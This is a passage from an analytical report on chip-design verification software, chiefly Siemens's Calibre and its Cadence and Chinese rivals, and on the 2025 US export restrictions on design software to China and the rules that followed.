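Cadence's Pegasus shows how a late deck can hurt a checker. DeepChip's *ESNUG 584 Item 1* (2018) relayed a second-hand report of a TSMC slide listing certified checkers. The boxes for Cadence's DRC tools were blank at 7 nanometres, an improved 7-nanometre version, and 5 nanometres. DeepChip concluded that the tools didn't work at those processes, though TSMC might not have finished the decks. That same year, Niehoff counted 49 of 50 TSMC designs for Calibre. Semiconductor Digest carries Cadence's later announcement that customers could sign off with TSMC-certified Pegasus decks at 16, 12 and 7 nanometres. By then many 7-nanometre customers had probably built their procedures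 around Calibre.

The gap in certification may have narrowed since. *Cadence expands TSMC partnership for AI and HPC design* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports certified Cadence flows for TSMC's N2P and A14 processes. But a flow includes many tools, so its certification doesn't establish that TSMC accepts Pegasus as the sole signoff checker.

An American or European designer who lost Calibre would face an unpleasant migration but probably wouldn't have to cancel a chip. A Chinese designer can't count on being able to switch, because an order that covered all three vendors would also remove Calibre's two best substitutes.

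### Chinese checkers

China's main candidate is Argus, from Empyrean Technology, the country's largest EDA company. A Chinese broker's note, *EDA：断供背景下国产替代曙光已现* (2025), says that Argus outperforms Calibre, supports FinFET processes and has Samsung's certification. (FinFETs are the transistors in most chips from about 16 down to 3 nanometres.) The note gives no benchmark for the performance claim, and brokers had strong reasons to be optimistic about Chinese suppliers in June 2025. The certification is better evidence, since Samsung has little to gain from approving a checker that doesn't work. But FinFET processes span a decade, and the note doesn't specify which one Samsung tested. It also concedes that Chinese tools trail well behind on advanced processes and that compatibility with foundries' design kits is a long-term challenge.

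Empyrean has also moved into memory. TrendForce's *Empyrean Reportedly Unveils China's First Full-Process EDA Platform for Memory Chip Production* (2025) describes tools that support mass production of Flash and DRAM. Memory is a sensible place to start because its layouts are very repetitive and because a memory company usually designs and manufactures its own chips, so it can decide to trust a checker without persuading anyone else.

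Huawei's own efforts are harder to assess. The company said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for processes of 14 nanometres and above. That claim covered a whole set of tools, so it is little evidence of how well Huawei can check layouts. The company now hopes to reach the equivalent of 1.4 nanometres by 2031 with a new chip architecture. Cao reports in the South China Morning Post that Empyrean has supported this plan with a version of Argus for stacked chips, but that analysts still expect progress to be difficult for Chinese vendors.

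Rhines told Frazzoli in 2023 that Chinese companies were slowly developing viable tools, though probably not for 7 nanometres and below. That still looks about right for physical verification, though Samsung's approval of Argus is the main reason to think it might be too pessimistic about Chinese tools. Rhines also expected piracy to matter more than Chinese competitors. A pirated copy of Calibre has a large advantage over Argus because it runs the decks foundries have already written. But it comes without support and may not run decks for later processes that need newer versions of the software.

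The feedback between foundries and designers could also work in Argus's favour inside China. Niehoff lists SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, among those where Calibre was dominant in 2019. While SMIC's customers can buy Calibre, neither they nor SMIC gain much from a second deck. If they could no longer buy it, SMIC would have to support another tool or lose their business. A designer making chips at SMIC needs only SMIC's approval. A Chinese company that manufactures at TSMC is in a much worse position, because TSMC has no comparable reason to write decks for Argus.

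### Open-source and academic checkers

KLayout is free and works well enough for research on ASAP7. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of KLayout and Calibre on the same foundry's rules, so nobody outside the industry can say how much slower or less complete KLayout is. Rhines objects to open-source EDA in general because the tools need support, and somebody has to pay for it.

Academic researchers have shown that speed, at least, is attainable. In *Design Rule Checking with a CNN Based Feature Extractor* (2020), Francisco, Lagare and colleagues trained a neural network to spot violations on the lowest metal layer, using artificial data from 50 memory designs. It ran 32 times faster than conventional checkers, but its accuracy of up to 92 percent is far too low for signoff.

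Better hardware can also make exact methods much faster. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) reports that cuLitho, Nvidia's software for mask preparation, checks mask rules 33 times faster on a graphics processor than on ordinary processors. Mask rules are much simpler than a full rule deck, covering only widths, spacings, areas and a few other properties. Still, the result suggests that a new entrant could match an established engine on basic geometry.

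Open-source tools have made more progress in earlier stages of chip design. OpenROAD, which automates layout, began in 2018 with $17.2 million from DARPA, the US defence research agency, according to Dallas Innovates' *Siemens Digital Industries Software to Acquire 2 EDA Companies*. In July 2026 Siemens agreed to buy Precision Innovations, which builds on OpenROAD. If that sum could start a usable layout system, a government could easily afford to fund a checking engine, but the foundries' cooperation would be harder to get.

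### What AI changes

AI coding agents make a new checking engine much cheaper to write. The algorithms are well known, open-source examples exist, and an agent can test its work by generating millions of small layouts and comparing its results with those of an existing checker. Handling hierarchy and scaling to a thousand processors would take longer, but an agent can measure its progress on these problems too. Cadence's KT Moore told Frazzoli in 2023 that a newcomer would need to match years of work by tens of thousands of people. That was a reasonable argument about engines at the time, but it is much weaker now.

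Agents can also write rule decks. *DRC-Coder* (2024) used agents running on GPT-4o and Llama 3 to turn seven design rules into checking code, and tested the code on 207 standard-cell layouts. Seven rules is far fewer than 25,000, but those models are now old, and the number of rules probably won't be an obstacle for long. The main obstacle is verifying that the code is correct, because a mistake in a deck can pass every test its author thought of and then appear in silicon, after the customer has paid for masks.

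Access to foundry data therefore matters more than the ability to write code. An outsider with a strong AI model lacks the foundry's confidential rules, which foundries share with only a few vendors, and the record of which layouts worked. A foundry has both, and could ask agents to translate its Calibre deck for another checker, run both tools on thousands of archived layouts, and investigate every disagreement. Grodd's collection of Checkmate designs served a similar purpose in 1994. So AI probably helps most where a foundry already wants a second tool, and does little for a startup without a foundry partner.

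A foundry might even write the whole checker itself. Rhines doubts that foundries will build their own EDA tools, partly because customers want software that works with any foundry. But Checkmate began as an in-house tool at Texas Instruments, and a foundry that had lost access to Calibre would care less about that convenience.

Siemens is using AI to tie Calibre more closely to the rest of the design process. Evertiq's *Siemens, TSMC advance AI-powered chip design automation* (2026) reports that Siemens and TSMC have enabled an agent that fixes design rule violations, uses Calibre as the checker, and links to Siemens's layout tools. Customers who rely on the agent will have to replace it too if they leave Calibre. This lock-in seems fairly weak, since the agents in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* do the same kind of repair with KLayout as the checker.

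Earning a foundry's trust in a new checker will take longer than writing the code, and how much longer depends on the manufacturing process. For an older process, the foundry has years of finished layouts and knows which ones produced working chips, so it could qualify a new checker in perhaps a year or two if it made this a priority. A new process has no such archive, and the foundry is still changing the rules. Without Calibre as a reference, it would have to find some of the checker's mistakes by manufacturing chips.

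## The 2025 US restrictions on sales to China

The US government can stop sales of Calibre in a day, and a foundry might need a year or two to qualify a replacement. On 23 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, stopped sales to China by writing to Siemens and Cadence. It sent Synopsys a similar letter six days later. BIS withdrew all three letters on 2 July as part of a trade deal with China.

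### Why US law reaches a German-owned vendor

Tony Hemmelgarn, who heads Siemens's industrial software business, announced from Plano, Texas, that BIS had notified Siemens Industry Software Inc. of the new controls (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). BIS could write to this American subsidiary without dealing with the parent company in Munich.

The regulations that BIS enforces also cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located". Calibre, which Mentor developed in the United States, remains subject to them when a distributor in Singapore resells it to China, or when one company in Shanghai passes it to another. Siemens therefore couldn't have avoided the letter's restrictions by selling Calibre through a German office. The regulations also cover some foreign-made products with controlled American content, so Siemens would have had to rebuild Calibre abroad with little or no American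 code.

BIS has enforced these rules against a vendor's Chinese subsidiary. Between 2015 and 2020, Cadence's subsidiary in China supplied design tools to Central South CAD Center, an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply organisations on this list. BIS counted 56 violations, including sales of the same categories of software that the 2025 letters covered, and valued the exports at about $45 million. Cadence admitted to the violations in a July 2025 settlement with BIS. The case shows that the rules apply to sales made inside China, but also that a vendor can break them for years before it is penalised.

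European governments have defied this kind of order before. In 1982 the Reagan administration told American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Western European governments ordered the companies to resume, and Washington gave up a few months later. Germany would have less leverage over Calibre because Siemens EDA has its headquarters in Oregon, while the pipeline subsidiaries were in Europe, where local governments could give them orders.

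### Earlier, narrower controls

Before 2025, the US government mostly restricted design software for particular customers or for the most advanced chips. In November 2021, for example, BIS sent Cadence an "is-informed" letter about Central South CAD Center alone, according to a U.S. Department of Justice filing. BIS uses such letters to impose a licence requirement on the company it writes to, without publishing a rule.

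The main published control dates from August 2022, when BIS (2022) restricted software "specially designed" for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors. These transistors, which replace FinFETs on the newest processes, have a gate that surrounds the channel on every side. BIS (2022) justified the control by saying that such chips are faster, use less energy and resist radiation better, which makes them useful in defence satellites. According to Kelley Drye's *U.S. Implements New Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, BIS put the software in a new category, 3D006, and delayed its control by 60 days to hear from industry.

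The words "specially designed" in the 2022 control exclude a lot of software. They apply less clearly to Calibre, whose checking engine works on both old and new processes, than to a tool written only for the new transistors. The 2022 control came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries, including Germany, that coordinate their export controls, whereas the United States imposed the 2025 restrictions alone.

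A later rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), dealt mainly with chipmaking equipment and memory. It also clarified the controls on software keys, the codes that unlock a program (Holland & Knight, 2024). A customer who already has Calibre installed still needs a new key when the licence expires, so controlling keys gives BIS some control over software already exported.

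### Forty days in 2025

The letters of 23 May were far broader. According to Cadence's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer design software and technology under two Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs) on the US control list, 3D991 for software and 3E991 for technology such as know-how. The requirement applied whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere in the world. Vendors could previously ship these lightly controlled items to most Chinese customers without a licence.

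Under that wording, a buyer's location mattered more than its nationality. Suppliers would have needed a license to sell to a European company's design office in Shanghai, just as they did to sell to a Chinese company. A civilian Chinese company's office in Singapore might have been able to keep buying, as long as nobody in China took part.

BIS justified the restrictions by citing an unacceptable risk that the software would end up in military use. In *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis considered this a new use of is-informed letters, which had traditionally named specific customers. The firm also connected the letters to Washington's negotiations with Beijing over rare earths, and suggested that BIS might retract them if relations improved. The military rationale may have been sincere, but it doesn't explain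 why BIS considered the risk acceptable again in July.

News of the letters broke on 28 May. Bloomberg Law's *US Tightens China Chip Curbs by Targeting Design Software* (2025) reported that BIS had told some of the leading vendors to halt shipments while the government considered a broader policy. Synopsys's shares fell 9.6 percent and Cadence's 10.7 percent (Jacobs, *Trump blocks China from key semiconductor design software*). Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys's chief executive, told investors that the company had received no notice and was keeping its forecasts. The notice came on 29 May, and the company suspended those forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025).

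Also on 29 May, an employee of a Chinese chip design company told Caixin Global that Calibre and Cadence's software could no longer be downloaded, but that Synopsys's still could (*Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads*, 2025). For those few days, a Chinese designer who had lost Calibre could presumably still get Synopsys's IC Validator.

Hemmelgarn confirmed on 4 June that Siemens had restricted access to everything in the two categories. That month the US and China agreed to ease some export restrictions on each other. Under the agreement, the US would allow shipments of design software, ethane and jet engines if Beijing approved exports of critical minerals faster, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Lifts Export Curbs on EDA Software to China* (2025).

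On 2 July, BIS told the three vendors and a pipeline company, Enterprise Products Partners, that the May requirements no longer applied (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*). Synopsys (2025) announced that the change took effect immediately and told its staff to expect full service in China within three business days. On 3 July, Hemmelgarn (2025) announced that Siemens had restored access and resumed sales and support. Synopsys and Cadence shares rose as much as 6 percent that day (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal*, 2025).

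### What a cutoff stops, and when

The damage from such a cutoff builds up over time. A vendor can close its download site and support desk within hours, but it can't remove software from a customer's computers. Kirkland & Ellis advised that the letters didn't affect copies already installed in China, although they prohibited updates, patches and other services.

| What the customer uses | Effect of a cutoff |
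|---|---|
| Downloads, patches and technical support | Stop at once |
| New licences and renewals | Stop at once |
| Installed copies | Run until the current licence expires |
| Existing rule decks | Run until the foundry issues a deck that needs newer software |

If, for illustration, licences lasted three years and their expiry dates were evenly spread, under 4 percent would expire within 40 days, a third within a year, and the rest over the following two years. A designer close to tape-out in June 2025 could probably have finished with the tools already installed, unless a serious bug appeared. A designer starting on a new process would have had trouble sooner, because the deck for that process would still have been changing.

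Remote access is a possible way around a cutoff. BIS has long held that a company doesn't export software by hosting it on an American server for foreigners to use, provided they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley explains this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In principle, a Chinese designer could upload a layout and have Calibre check it in the US. But few would want to send their most valuable file to a country that had just cut them off, and a vendor might not want to rely on this interpretation while under BIS scrutiny.

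No one seems to have published a measurement of the harm to Chinese designers. A chip takes one to two years to design, so a 40-day restriction would be hard to detect in the number or quality of chips. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what a longer restriction would do.

The vendors' losses are easier to see, but it is hard to tell how much of them the restrictions caused. Synopsys's 22 percent fall in Chinese revenue in fiscal 2025 can't be entirely due to the letter. The company was already expecting a decline in China before the letter arrived, and the restrictions on it lasted 34 days, about 9 percent of a year. Losing every sale in that period would explain less than half of the fall if sales were spread evenly, though sales are uneven and some customers may have stayed away afterwards. When access returned, Cadence warned investors that some customers might already have found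 replacements, but companies routinely list such risks.

### The arguments over using the chokepoint

A cutoff meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking works only if US law reaches every major vendor, Chinese customers can't switch in time, the loss hurts China more than the United States, and Washington can keep the restriction in place.

US legal reach is the easiest point to establish. All three vendors stopped or restricted sales when BIS told them to, and together they account for more than 70 percent of China's EDA market according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025), or about 80 percent according to Jacobs. But an is-informed letter binds only its recipient, as Kirkland & Ellis points out, so a smaller vendor that received no letter could have gone on selling. This matters little for physical verification, where the only strong alternatives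 to Calibre belong to Synopsys and Cadence. BIS could also close the gap with a published rule.

Whether China could switch to domestic tools in time is more disputed. TrendForce cites Reuters as saying that long-term restrictions would have significantly hindered China's chip design industry, and the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times as saying that Chinese tools lag most in gate-all-around design. The usual objection is that a cutoff speeds up work on substitutes. Shares in the Chinese tool makers Empyrean, Primarius and Semitronix rose by more than 10 percent on news of the letters, so investors evidently expected them to gain customers.

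Both sides could be right about different periods. A cutoff would probably set back Chinese designers working on advanced processes by several years, but give Chinese software suppliers the customers and foundry cooperation they now lack. The objection is stronger for software than for chipmaking machines. ChinaTalk argues that China might take years to recover if its lithography machines stopped working, because it has no comparable domestic machines. China already has a checker of its own, and a cutoff would push Chinese foundries to support it.

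The claim that China would lose more is based on what the software makes possible. The findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a bill on chipmaking equipment, state that AI is transforming the military balance and that America and its allies lead in the software needed to design advanced chips. On this view, delaying Chinese AI chips matters far more than a vendor's lost sales.

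Jacobs raises the opposing worry that American firms would lose revenue and become less competitive. If Synopsys and Cadence lost all their Chinese revenue and kept spending the same shares of revenue on research, their research budgets would shrink by about $500 million a year, or roughly a seventh. That would hurt, but they probably wouldn't lose their lead within a few years. Retaliation is a bigger problem for Washington because it harms companies outside the EDA industry. A shortage of critical minerals can stop American factories within months, while a Chinese designer with installed tools might barely notice a software cutoff in that time. China may well have the stronger position in a short dispute, even if it would lose more from a long one.

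This makes a cutoff hard to sustain. In 2025 Washington lifted the restriction after 40 days in return for minerals. Supporters of the deal could reasonably call that a success, since the letters helped the United States get something it needed. But the deal also covered ethane and jet engines, so nobody can tell how much Beijing conceded for the software. The deal also weakens the military case for the letters, because a restriction that is traded away can't deny China the tools for years. Chinese customers learned that their access depends on trade talks, so they have reason to prepare for the next cutoff even while they can buy Calibre freely.

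ChinaTalk suggests that Congress could make controls last by writing them into law. A president could then tell Beijing that the administration had no power to lift them, which might also reduce retaliation. ChinaTalk concedes that China might retaliate anyway, and that a president who wanted a deal could enforce the law loosely. Loose enforcement seems especially likely for software, because the government could issue licences quietly and no shipment would pass through a port.

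### US measures since the truce

After the US withdrew the restrictions in July 2025, the vendors could again sell most design software to most Chinese customers. Other rules stayed in place, including the control on software for designing gate-all-around transistors and the restrictions on sales to military users and companies on the Entity List.

The truce nearly failed within months. On 10 October 2025, after China announced wider controls on rare earths, President Trump threatened export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He didn't define the term, but design software was an obvious candidate. The two governments reached a new truce at the end of October, and the threatened controls never took effect. As part of the truce, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended a rule that extended restrictions on listed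 companies to their affiliates. Unless the suspension was extended beyond 9 November 2026, EDA vendors would need licences to supply many Chinese companies that aren't on the list themselves.

Congress has been considering a more lasting measure, the MATCH Act, since April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version, but the bill had not become law when ChinaTalk analysed it in mid-2026. It aims mainly to make the Netherlands and Japan match American controls on chipmaking machines, and the House text doesn't mention EDA. Its list of "key chokepoint" products covers chipmaking equipment and the software and components that go with it, which wouldn't naturally include a tool for checking layouts.

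Another part of the House text could still affect Calibre. It would require a licence to supply any "applicable item" to certain Chinese factories, and the government would normally refuse it. An applicable item is anything that is, or can be made, subject to US export rules, which includes Calibre. The factories include Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, and facilities of the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Designers without factories could still buy the software.

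If SMIC lost Calibre, its customers might still own the checker but lack current rules for it, which would push SMIC towards Empyrean's Argus. The House version of the bill would expire after five years, which may be about as long as SMIC would need to switch, although ChinaTalk describes the bill's controls as almost immutable.

BIS's newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The announcement from BIS (2026) covers only remote access to AI chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's fuller summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also describes stricter treatment of chip designers. Neither document mentions a new control on design software.

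The stricter treatment builds on a rule from January 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that BIS introduced it after chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can establish otherwise. One way to do this, described in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, is for the designer to obtain "approved" status or, for a limited time, "authorized" status. In April, BIS (2026) allowed designers that apply for approval by 31 December 2026 to still count as authorised for 180 days. The November rule leaves foundries fewer ways to clear chips from designers with neither status, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

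A Chinese designer can therefore buy Calibre, pass every check in TSMC's deck, and still be unable to get the chip made. The rule probably reduces Chinese demand for Calibre on TSMC's advanced processes, even though it doesn't restrict any licences. It also gives designers another reason to move to SMIC.
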